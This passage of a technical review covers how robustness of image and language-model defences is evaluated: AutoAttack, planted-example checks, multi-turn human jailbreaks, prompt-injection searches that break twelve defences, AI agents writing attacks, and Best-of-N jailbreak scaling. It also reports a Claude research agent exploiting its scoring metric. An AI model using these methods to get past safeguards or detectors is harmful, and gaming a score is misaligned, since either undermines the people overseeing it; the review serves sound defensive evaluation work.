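The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label and keeps pulling the search back towards the original image. The fourth is a random search. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how much the choice of attack can matter. Against a 2019 defence that restricts a network's internal features, the PGD attack in the original paper left 32.32% accuracy, AutoAttack's version of PGD left 8.16%, and FAB left 0.71%.

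RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test, so every defence gets the same minimum level of scrutiny and readers do not have to compare each inventor's own attack. The scores are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, and Liu and colleagues later lowered many of them with automatically built sets of attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues caution that attacks designed to avoid manual tuning do not necessarily work well on every model.

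### Whether one attack is best everywhere

If one attack were always the strongest, testers could run it and ignore the rest. Sheatsley and colleagues looked for such an attack by taking known ones apart and recombining the pieces. They had four choices of loss, three ways of weighting the pixels, three measures of distance, four optimisers, and two optional extras, a random start and a change of variables:

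$$4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 = 576$$

Eight of these combinations were existing attacks and 568 were new. The researchers ran them on seven datasets, including images, network traffic, phishing websites and malware, against networks with and without adversarial training. No attack was best at every budget.

On MNIST, they ranked the 192 attacks for each distance measure by the smallest change that brought accuracy below 1%.

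| What the cap limits | Best existing attack | Its rank among 192 | Change it needed | Change the best new attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | JSMA | 30th | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Overall size of the change | Carlini–Wagner | 69th | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Change to any one pixel | AutoAttack's PGD with the rescaled loss | 17th | 0.24 | 0.22 |

When the change to each pixel was capped, as is usual in defence papers, the best existing attack needed only a slightly larger change than the best new attack. Standard PGD ranked 49th and needed a change of 0.29. The gaps were much larger for the other two measures, so a tester who uses an unusual cap has less reason to trust the standard attacks.

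The ranking also depends on the target accuracy. FAB and a similar attack called DeepFool reduced accuracy steeply with very small changes but never brought it below 1%, so they failed by this measure. The researchers prefer to compare attacks over the whole range of budgets, and they sometimes count computing time as part of the budget. The best attack may therefore depend on how much time the attacker has.

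The paper judges each attack against the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 attacks reached at each budget. It calls this an upper bound on attack performance, but the bound applies only to attacks in the collection. All 576 also depend on the model's gradients, so a defence that masks them could defeat every attack. The paper suggests adding BPDA as another component, which would help in some of those cases.

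### AI agents that attack image defences

Skilled attention is scarce, and language models might supply more of it. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether an AI agent can break a defence on its own, given the code. The benchmark filtered 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defences with published code, then kept the 51 implementations, from 46 papers, that could be made to work. It also includes 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. For each defence, the agent must alter 1,000 images within the usual limits on how much each image can change. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean ones.

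The agent works in the order a human attacker would. Of the 51 research implementations, the version built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed each stage for the following numbers:

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Carry out PGD | 11 |

Most of the agent's failures came before it began an attack. It never got a usable version of the code running for 20 of the 51 defences, and no model broke any of the 16 written in an old version of TensorFlow. When the agent obtained a gradient that was no use for the attack, it never found a fix. A failed attack by such an agent is therefore very weak evidence of robustness, because the cause is often just code that is hard to work with.

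Tramèr and colleagues had broken thirteen defences, one of which keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Its stated purpose is to mask gradients. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of an implementation of this defence from 85% to 2%. The benchmark's researchers warn that they may have run some defences with poor settings, so a break in their test does not prove that the original method is vulnerable.

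In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published in July 2025, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the research implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research implementations, compared with 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two did about equally well on the exercises. Agents built on later models could well do better. For attacks on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents running an automated research process discovered white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

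These results qualify the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. An agent that reads the code and adjusts its attack does a simple form of the work that Tramèr and colleagues did by hand, but at 37%, it is still far from replacing an expert.

### Checking that the attack works

Testers can look for a broken search without knowing how to repair it. The first four checks below follow from the logic of the bound and cost little:

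1. Increase the number of steps until the ASR stops rising. If the tester keeps the best image found so far, a longer search cannot lose successes.
2. Raise the cap. The ASR must not fall, and a much larger cap should raise it markedly.
3. Remove the cap. The ASR must reach 100%.
4. Compare the attack with cruder ones. If a one-step attack, images prepared on another model or 100,000 random points within the cap succeed where PGD fails, PGD is stuck.

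Athalye and colleagues, who list most of these signs, warn that they may not reveal every case of masking. An attack can pass all four and still miss adversarial examples at the cap that matters. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore propose a more direct check, which is to plant adversarial examples in the defended model and see whether the attack finds them. It works as follows for each test image:

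1. Generate random variants of the image, some well inside the cap and some exactly at its edge.
2. Run them through the defended network without its last layer, and record the internal features.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the inner variants from the edge variants. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the clean image. Every edge variant is now an adversarial example within the cap, so a sound attack should find one.
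5. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries. If these succeed nearly as often, the test is too easy to be informative.

Only the last layer changes, so whatever obstructs the gradient in the original defence should obstruct it here too. The attack's score is the share of images for which it finds an adversarial example, and the researchers require a score of at least 95%.

The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and the test led to the discovery that the other two were also weak.

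One of the two defences had a claimed robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found planted examples for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had left part of the network in training mode, so the network changed while the attack was running. After the researchers fixed this and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found planted examples for 100% of images, and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

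The other defence used a detector, so the test needs two versions. In one, the planted examples evade the detector, and in the other, the attack has to find planted examples that trigger it. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one version. The original attack scored 26% and 63%. A new attack targeting both the classifier and the detector scored 99%, and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

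A short calculation shows how the score affects the meaning of a null result. Let p be the tester's initial probability that an image is vulnerable, and s the probability that the attack finds an adversarial example when there is one. After a failed attack, the probability that the image is vulnerable is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,p}{(1-s)\,p + (1-p)}.$$

If p is 50% and s is 4%, the result is 49%, so the tester has learned almost nothing from the failed attack. With p still at 50%, raising s to 99% lowers the result to 1%. The calculation assumes that planted examples are as hard to find as natural ones, which nobody can guarantee.

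### What passing the checks leaves open

Two of the thirteen original evaluations passed the planted-example test despite being flawed. In one, the attack moved away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not reveal this error because the modified network classifies every clean image correctly. In the other, random sampling found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test any harder.

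Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because planted examples lie at random places on the edge of the permitted region, whereas a defence's natural adversarial examples may occupy much smaller areas. The standard test also works only on networks with a simple last layer, so inventors of unusual defences have to design their own version.

An attack's successes still count when it fails the test. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defences scored below 95% themselves, including two taken from AutoAttack. The adversarial images they found are real, so their ASR is still a valid lower bound, but a better attack probably exists.

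Adversarial training gives an idea of the gap that can remain after careful evaluation. Athalye and colleagues noted that its inventors had carried out all the checks for masked gradients that Athalye's team recommended, and the team found no sign of masking in its own tests. AutoAttack still lowered the reported robust accuracy by the three points mentioned earlier.

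## Known attacks against defences built to stop them

A published attack can run correctly and still be a poor test of a defence, because the developers knew about that attack when they built the defence. They may have trained the model to resist it, written a filter that recognises it, or patched the weakness it relied on. A low success rate then shows mainly that these measures work against that attack. It is still a valid lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate (ASR), but the true value could be anywhere above it.

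### How the gap grows

Defences for language models often develop in roughly this order:

1. Researchers or hobbyists publish attacks that work on current models.
2. Developers collect these attacks and use them to design, train or tune a defence.
3. They compare several versions and keep the one that the collected attacks defeat least often.
4. They report the success rate of the same attacks, or close relatives, as evidence of robustness.

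Steps 2 and 3 push down the success rate of the known attacks, but neither requires the worst-case ASR to fall. Let K be the set of known attacks, D the set of designs the developer considers, and ASR(a, d) the success rate of attack a against design d. The developer chooses

$$\hat d = \arg\min_{d \in D}\ \max_{a \in K} ASR(a,d).$$

As with the obscurity that Uesato and colleagues describe, a design can win this comparison through either a low worst-case rate or a large gap between its worst-case and measured rates. Suppose design A cuts the worst-case rate from 100% to 60%, and its measured rate is 10% because the known attacks still succeed in that share of cases. Design B blocks only the known attacks, so its measured rate is 0% but its worst-case rate is still 100%. The developer chooses B because its measured rate is lower.

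Measuring a model's accuracy on its training examples creates a similar problem. A model usually does better on those examples than on new ones, because training also fits it to their accidental features. In the extreme case, a model memorises every training example, scores 100% on them and learns nothing else. The equivalent defence refuses only the prompts on a list of 500 known jailbreaks. Its ASR on the list is 0%, but it gives no protection against any other prompt.

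As with choosing among attacks, testing on held-out cases corrects for luck in choosing among defence designs. If a developer compares 20 designs on 50 attack cases, and each design has a true failure rate of 10% with independent results, the lowest measured rate will average about 3%. On fresh cases of the same kind, the selected design's failure rate would average 10%.

Fresh cases do not solve the larger problem that an adversary chooses the attack after the developer has chosen the defence. New photographs for an image classifier come from much the same source as the old ones, and nobody picks them to cause errors, whereas an adversary looks for inputs the defence handles badly. Nasr and colleagues argue that real attacks will therefore always differ from the collected ones, and that security cannot rely on "good faith" generalisation. In their experience, defences with near-zero attack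 success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

Developers can reduce the effect by generating new attacks against the current model throughout training, as adversarial training does for image classifiers, so that the model cannot succeed by memorising a fixed list. Nasr and colleagues consider this the only form of training on attacks that has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

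### Human conversations against single-message tests

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Li, Han and colleagues (August 2024), gave an early demonstration for language models. Experienced red teamers, people who test AI systems by attacking them, tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They used an ordinary chat window and could send as many messages as they liked in each conversation. Each person had at most 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same one.

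For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six published automated attacks with their default settings. These attacks try to succeed in a single message.

| Defence | Best automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks | Human red teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (changes the model's internal representations) | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT (adversarial training on internal representations) | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
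| DERTA (trains the model on its outputs) | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

The red teamers also succeeded on 70.4% of requests against CYGNET, a closed model whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for every attack they tried. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because they could not run the automated attacks on CYGNET under their own conditions.

Li and colleagues had excluded defences tuned against one particular attack, so memorised attacks do not explain these results. Each standard test used only one message. A developer who used only those tests did not measure how well a defence held up over a longer conversation, and had no reason to improve its performance there.

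The figures in the table are not directly comparable, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A conversation gives an attacker more options than a single message, so the human figures are lower bounds only for adversaries who can converse with the model. Anyone using a typical chat service can do this, which makes conversation the more realistic threat model. The attack budgets also differed, although successful human jailbreaks took only 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

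Li and colleagues also tested a model that its developers had trained to forget hazardous biological knowledge. Human red teamers recovered the answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined. The red teamers had no technical background in biosecurity, but they had no time limit per question and spent 240 hours in total.

The researchers then published a dataset of 537 successful conversations. It is useful for building better defences, but a developer who trains on it can no longer use those conversations to test how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

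### New attacks on an improved agent

The same problem appeared in a commercial model when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute raised an agent's hijacking rate from 11% to 81%. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks significantly better than the version before it and was among the best performers on AgentDojo, the test suite CAISI used. Someone relying on the old attacks would have seen clear progress and a fairly low remaining risk.

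The 81% comes from held-out tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office. Holding tasks out matters because an attack can overfit to the task it was written for and fail on others. CAISI found that the attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which simulate travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. NIST concludes that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the environment they are attacking.

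The rise of 70 percentage points may have occurred because the new attacks are stronger against models in general, or because they exploit weaknesses particular to this version. Running them on the earlier version of Claude would help distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the baseline understated the threat by at least 70 points.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues published in October 2025, is the broadest test of this kind. The researchers, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, examined twelve defences that rely on four different ideas:

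- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a protective prompt that its developers optimised against known attacks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that try to block malicious text. The first three are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks.
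- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as malicious if the model fails. MELON runs the agent twice, as described below.

Nasr and colleagues also used four families of attack. All four repeatedly propose attack texts, score them, select the promising ones and use those to propose better ones. The families differ in how they propose the texts.

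The gradient attack was GCG, which the researchers used only against RPO because they consider gradient methods unreliable for text. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposed a text, received the defended system's response and a score, and revised the text over five rounds. It ran 32 of these sessions for each case, and training then adjusted its weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. The model was also given the methodology section of the paper that introduced the defence.

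The search attack used an evolutionary algorithm. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a selection of earlier attempts, with feedback on how the target had responded, and wrote eight new versions at a time. Another model rated each result from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries per case. The fourth family of attacks came from a contest with $20,000 in prizes, which more than 500 people entered.

| Defence | Automated attack | Attack success rate |
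|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
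| MELON | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

The tests used different tasks and models, so the table is not a ranking. The figures for the four filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Data Sentinel, the attack had to evade the detector and make the model do a different task, such as sorting spam instead of judging the sentiment of a text. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would.

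Data Sentinel's developers had tried some adaptive attacks and reported that the detector missed almost nothing. The defence also stopped all of the new attack's early attempts, which were simple, but midway through training the attack found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. Most of the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had also undergone an inadequate adaptive test.

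### The same cases with a template and a search

Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the defences with both a fixed attack and the search, using 80 prompt-injection cases from AgentDojo. The fixed attack, a template supplied with the test suite, presents the malicious instruction as important. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed with the defence in place.

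| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
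| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The template fails on the undefended GPT-5 Mini. It also never succeeds with a defence in place, whereas the search then succeeds in 47% to 81% of cases.

Nasr and colleagues summarise the results for the two prompting defences by contrasting an ASR as low as 1% for the template attack with one above 95% for the search attack. The contrast is real, but its size depends on the model. The 1% matches Spotlighting's result on MetaSecAlign, a model its developers had already trained against prompt injection. On Gemini, the template attack got past Spotlighting in 28% of cases, so the baseline already showed a serious problem.

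Nasr and colleagues also conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. This fits three of the four models they tested, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 cases, that difference is too large to put down to chance. It might shrink with a larger search budget, which they expect would break GPT-5 Mini too.

Comparing MetaSecAlign with its base model, Llama 3.3 70B, gives the clearest measurement of the selection effect. MetaSecAlign's developers trained it to resist template attacks in a simpler setting without tools.

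| Model | Template | Search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 65 points |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 91 points |

By the template's measure, the training removed six-sevenths of the vulnerability. By the search's measure, it protected about three cases in 80. The baseline was a loose lower bound before the training and a much looser one afterwards. (MetaSecAlign's developers reported a template ASR of 2%; the 5% is what Nasr and colleagues measured on their own selection of cases.)

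### What knowing the design adds

The search attack reacts to feedback from the target, but anyone can run the same program on a new system without redesigning it. Used this way, it counts as a very strong baseline attack. It becomes an adaptive attack when the tester also gives it information about the defence.

MELON runs the agent on the user's task and records its tool calls. It then runs the agent again on the same material, but replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the material. If the agent makes any of the same tool calls in both runs, MELON attributes them to an instruction hidden in the material.

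On Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed template got past MELON in 23% of cases. The search reached 76% without information about the defence, because by chance it found texts that triggered the malicious action only in the real run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a full description of MELON, it quickly began to target such texts and reached 95%.

These proportions probably vary a lot between defences. MELON depends on an attacker not knowing about the second run, so a description of it is unusually useful to an attacker. A detector has no comparable secret, but Nasr and colleagues still gave the search inside information by providing each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. The texts that succeeded often looked harmless out of context, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages.

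### People against the automated search

The contest covered 29 scenarios on which Nasr and colleagues had also run the search. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. If the search had been the only test, nine of the 29 systems would have appeared secure.

The fairest conclusion from this difference is that many independent attackers find weaknesses that a single run of the search misses, not that a typical person is a better attacker than the search. Hundreds of people could attempt each scenario, whereas the search had one run, and its results vary considerably between runs. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Several runs of the search might close part of the difference.

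Most submissions to the contest failed. Success rates were usually below 15%, and the rate for GPT-5 with the Protect AI detector rounds to 0.0%, yet Nasr and colleagues report that participants defeated every challenge. The two statements may use different definitions of success, since the contest required the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, whereas the paper's main results count only the attacker's task.

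### AI agents that design attacks

If a program could redesign an attack for every new defence, testers could run an adaptive attack as easily as they now run a baseline. *Claudini* is the most direct attempt at this for language models. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, more than 30 published attack algorithms and their results. The agent repeatedly wrote a new algorithm, ran it, checked the score and tried to improve the algorithm.

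The algorithms search for a short string x that makes a model produce a chosen output with tokens t₁ to t_T. They minimise the loss

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid C(x),\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where C(x) is the full prompt with the string in it and p<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model gives to each token. The loss is low when the model is likely to produce the whole output. It gives the agent a precise score after every experiment, which makes this kind of research easier to automate than most.

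One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that judges whether messages are safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The March 2026 version of the paper reports that the best new algorithm succeeded on 40% of these, while existing algorithms succeeded on at most 10%. A later version reports 80% for the new algorithms and 48% for the best existing one.

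In the other experiment, the agent never saw the defence it would eventually break. It developed algorithms that made three small undefended models produce random strings of tokens. The researchers then ran the best algorithms on MetaSecAlign 70B to try to make it output a fixed word. One algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases. The best existing attack reached 56% in the March version, and 82% in the later version after its settings were tuned automatically.

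By the definitions used here, the attack on the safeguard model was adaptive, because the agent developed it on that model. The attack on MetaSecAlign was a baseline, because the researchers ran a general algorithm designed without using that defence. It still succeeded completely, so a better general search is sometimes enough without adapting the attack to the defence. As the 82% figure shows, much of the improvement can come from tuning an old attack's settings.

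The agents mostly recombined and tuned published methods. They did far worse without the library of earlier attacks, so their success depends on human research. They also tended to overfit. After about 95 versions in the safeguard experiment, Claude began to exploit the scoring, for example by starting each search from the previous best string. This cut the loss on the training request from about 1.2 to 0.03 but did not help on the held-out requests. Defences that memorise known attacks overfit in a similar way, which can also be detected with held-out cases.

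All these attacks are white-box. Anyone can download the parameters of both targets, but outsiders attacking a closed model lack that access, so the results are not lower bounds on the threat they pose.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an agent for up to 15 rounds, using only the agent's replies to change tactics. Against recent frontier models, the attacker's first message succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases, and the full 15 rounds in 8.3% to 19.0%. It is unclear from these figures how much of the increase comes from adapting, because fifteen independent attempts that each worked 1% of the time would succeed at least once in about 14% of cases. The evidence that the attackers found something new is better, because their messages had little similarity to those in existing benchmarks. Combining three attacking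 models also uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

*Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least have to survive attacks designed by AI agents. Such a test would be harder to overfit than a list of prompts, because the agent writes new attacks for each defence. But if it became the standard test, developers would use it while building their defences and keep the designs it failed to break. Some of those designs would be robust, but others would only obstruct the agent's methods, for instance by masking the gradients that all of *Claudini*'s best algorithms depend on. Nasr and colleagues advise against treating automated attacks as a target for defences because surviving them is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

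### How far these results apply to ordinary attackers

Defenders can object that few real attackers resemble those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They do not regard a defence as secure if a GPU cluster can defeat it in 24 hours. A company whose attackers mostly copy prompts from the internet may reasonably also care how hard a defence is to break.

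The researchers partly accept this objection, saying that detectors can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks and are therefore a useful but limited part of a defence. Their results support this. With PIGuard in place, the template's success rate on Gemini fell from 30% to 0%, and the median number of queries in successful searches rose from 13 to 46. However, the agent also completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks, 39% instead of 74%.

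How much a defence helps depends on the mix of attackers. Suppose a share q of attacks come from people who search for a weakness, and the rest use the template. The overall success rate is then

$$(1-q)\,ASR_{\text{template}} + q\,ASR_{\text{search}}.$$

With q at 10%, the attack success rate would be 41.5% for Llama 3.3 70B and 14.1% for MetaSecAlign. The training would therefore prevent about two-thirds of successful attacks, a substantial benefit even though the search almost completely defeats this defence. With q at 100%, the training would prevent only 4%.

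This argument for the defences is weak because q does not stay fixed. When the template stops working, some of its users will look for another attack, and they won't have to discover it themselves if a skilled person has published one, as happened with the public jailbreak that FAR.AI used unchanged on DeepSeek's model. CAISI's new attacks worked in environments they weren't designed for, which suggests that others could reuse them with little effort. A low template ASR is therefore better evidence about attacks now in circulation than about future ones.

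The contest gives mixed evidence on how defences affect attackers of varying skill. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). PromptGuard probably did not make the model easier to attack. Participants chose which challenges to attempt and how often to resubmit, so these rates reflect their effort as well as the strength of the defence.

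The twelve failures also do not show that every defence would fail, because Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Planted text cannot change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs do not depend on recognising known attacks, but they suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read a message before it can decide what to do.

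## How attempts and computation move the bound

An attack that fails once may work on the fiftieth try, so an attack success rate (ASR) always applies to an attack with a particular budget. Many testers report the rate for a single attempt, although most adversaries can make more than one. How much extra attempts help depends on how the system's weakness is spread across the test cases.

### From one attempt to many

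Suppose each attempt on a case succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

$$ASR(K) = 1 - (1-p)^K.$$

With p at 1%, the attacker succeeds within 90 attempts about 60% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts needed for a chosen chance of success t:

$$K = \frac{\ln(1-t)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

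At 1% per attempt, an even chance takes 69 attempts.

Real test sets mix easy and hard cases. If case i has its own success probability p<sub>i</sub>, the ASR over n cases is

$$ASR(K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right].$$

When p varies across cases, the ASR after repeated attempts can never exceed what the simple formula gives for the average p. It is often far lower, because the attack succeeds early on the easy cases and further attempts on them add nothing. Suppose the attack works 2% of the time on half the cases and never on the other half. The single-attempt ASR is still 1%, but after 90 attempts it is 42% instead of the 60% the formula gives, and it can never pass 50%.

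CAISI measured how repeated attempts affect attack success against its agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's post describes five malicious tasks, from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with a single attempt. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

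If the chance of success per attempt had been 57% in every case, the probability of 25 straight failures would have been less than one in a billion, and the average success rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. The chance of success must therefore have varied widely between cases. CAISI's results by task support this, since the agent often downloaded and ran a malicious script but rarely finished stealing files.

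The cases that survived 25 attempts were not necessarily safe. A case with a 0.5% chance of being broken on each attempt would survive all 25 attempts 88% of the time.

### Why the unbroken share can follow a power law

A common way to describe varying success probabilities is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). A small a puts many cases close to zero. If p follows this distribution, the share of cases still unbroken after K attempts is

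$$U(K) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^K\right] = \frac{\Gamma(b+K)\,\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+K)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,K^{-a},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the approximation holds for large K. The unbroken share falls as a power of K. The reason is that K attempts break most cases with p well above 1/K and few of those well below it. Under a Beta distribution, the share of cases with p below 1/K shrinks in proportion to K<sup>−a</sup>.

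When a = 1, U(K) = b/(b + K) exactly. The table compares this case with the two earlier examples. All three have a single-attempt ASR of 1%.

| How p varies between cases | 1 attempt | 90 attempts | 900 attempts | 9,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every case | 1% | 60% | 99.99% | About 100% |
| Beta distribution with a = 1, b = 99 | 1% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 2% in half the cases, 0% in the rest | 1% | 42% | 50% | 50% |

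A tester who knows only the single-attempt rate cannot tell these apart, and a second measurement may not be enough to distinguish them either. Both of CAISI's averages fit a Beta distribution with a ≈ 0.23 and b ≈ 0.17, but they also fit a test set in which the attack never works on a fifth of the cases and works about 71% of the time on the rest. After 250 attempts, the average would be 88% under the Beta distribution but still 80% for the other test set.

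### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that jailbreak success follows a power law. Its attack needs no access to the model's internals. It randomly alters a forbidden request, for example by scrambling letters or changing capitalization, and sends new versions until one gets a harmful answer or it has made N attempts.

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested its attack on 159 requests and checked by hand every response that its automated judge flagged, because judge errors build up over many attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the unaltered requests when asked once. With 100 altered versions of each request, the attack success rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% to 50%.

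Across many models, the results fitted

$$-\log(ASR) = c\,N^{-r},$$

with constants c and r for each model. When an attack has broken nearly every case, −log(ASR) almost equals the unbroken share, so this law and the Beta model nearly agree. They differ at low success rates. At an ASR of 10%, −log(ASR) is 2.3 while the unbroken share is 0.9.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the ASR at the full budget of 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the attack may eventually break any request, but say this needs confirming at much larger budgets. A curve through the two Sonnet results would reach about 93% at a million attempts, which is 100 times more than anyone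 tested.

Retrying helps only if the attempts differ. Hughes and colleagues found that resending the same text achieved little when the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, was zero. Even at the normal temperature, 500 altered text requests gave an attack success rate 3.5 to 22 times that of 500 plain repetitions on the strongest models.

This also affects how testers calculate success at smaller budgets. Instead of rerunning the attack, they can store M attempts on a request, count the k successes, and work out the chance that a random selection of N attempts contains at least one:

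$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}$$

With 5 successes among 100 stored attempts, a random draw of 10 contains at least one success 42% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a later study of the same attack, warns that the formula is exact for the stored attempts but describes an attacker only if those attempts really differ from one another. It recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by N, the number of stored attempts. A ratio near 1 is a good sign, while a low ratio means that the attacker is mostly repeating the same attempt.

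### A drifting exponent

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. Biroli attacked five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. For the main test of larger budgets, he made 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful requests against two of the models. The steepness of the curve at a given budget is the local exponent,

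$$\nu(N) = -\frac{d\log U(N)}{d\log N}.$$

Under a power law, the exponent ν settles at a constant. In Biroli's data it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Making ten times as many attempts breaks about a fifth of the cases still unbroken when the exponent is 0.1, and 99% of them when it is 2.

Biroli explains the drift by assuming that p has a roughly log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. This makes very hard cases rarer than under the Beta distribution that, by Biroli's account, Feng and colleagues assumed in 2026 to derive a power law. When fitted to at most 100 attempts, both models can predict the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts. Biroli's model was typically off by a factor of at most 1.2, the Beta model by 1.3 to 1.9, and a plain power law by 1.4 to 20, depending on the judge.

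At the largest budgets, the curve can bend again because the test set is finite. Once the attack has broken all but the hardest request, the curve depends only on that request's p, so it falls exponentially. Biroli thinks this could explain an exponential stage that other researchers have reported. With a larger set of requests, the bend would come at a larger budget.

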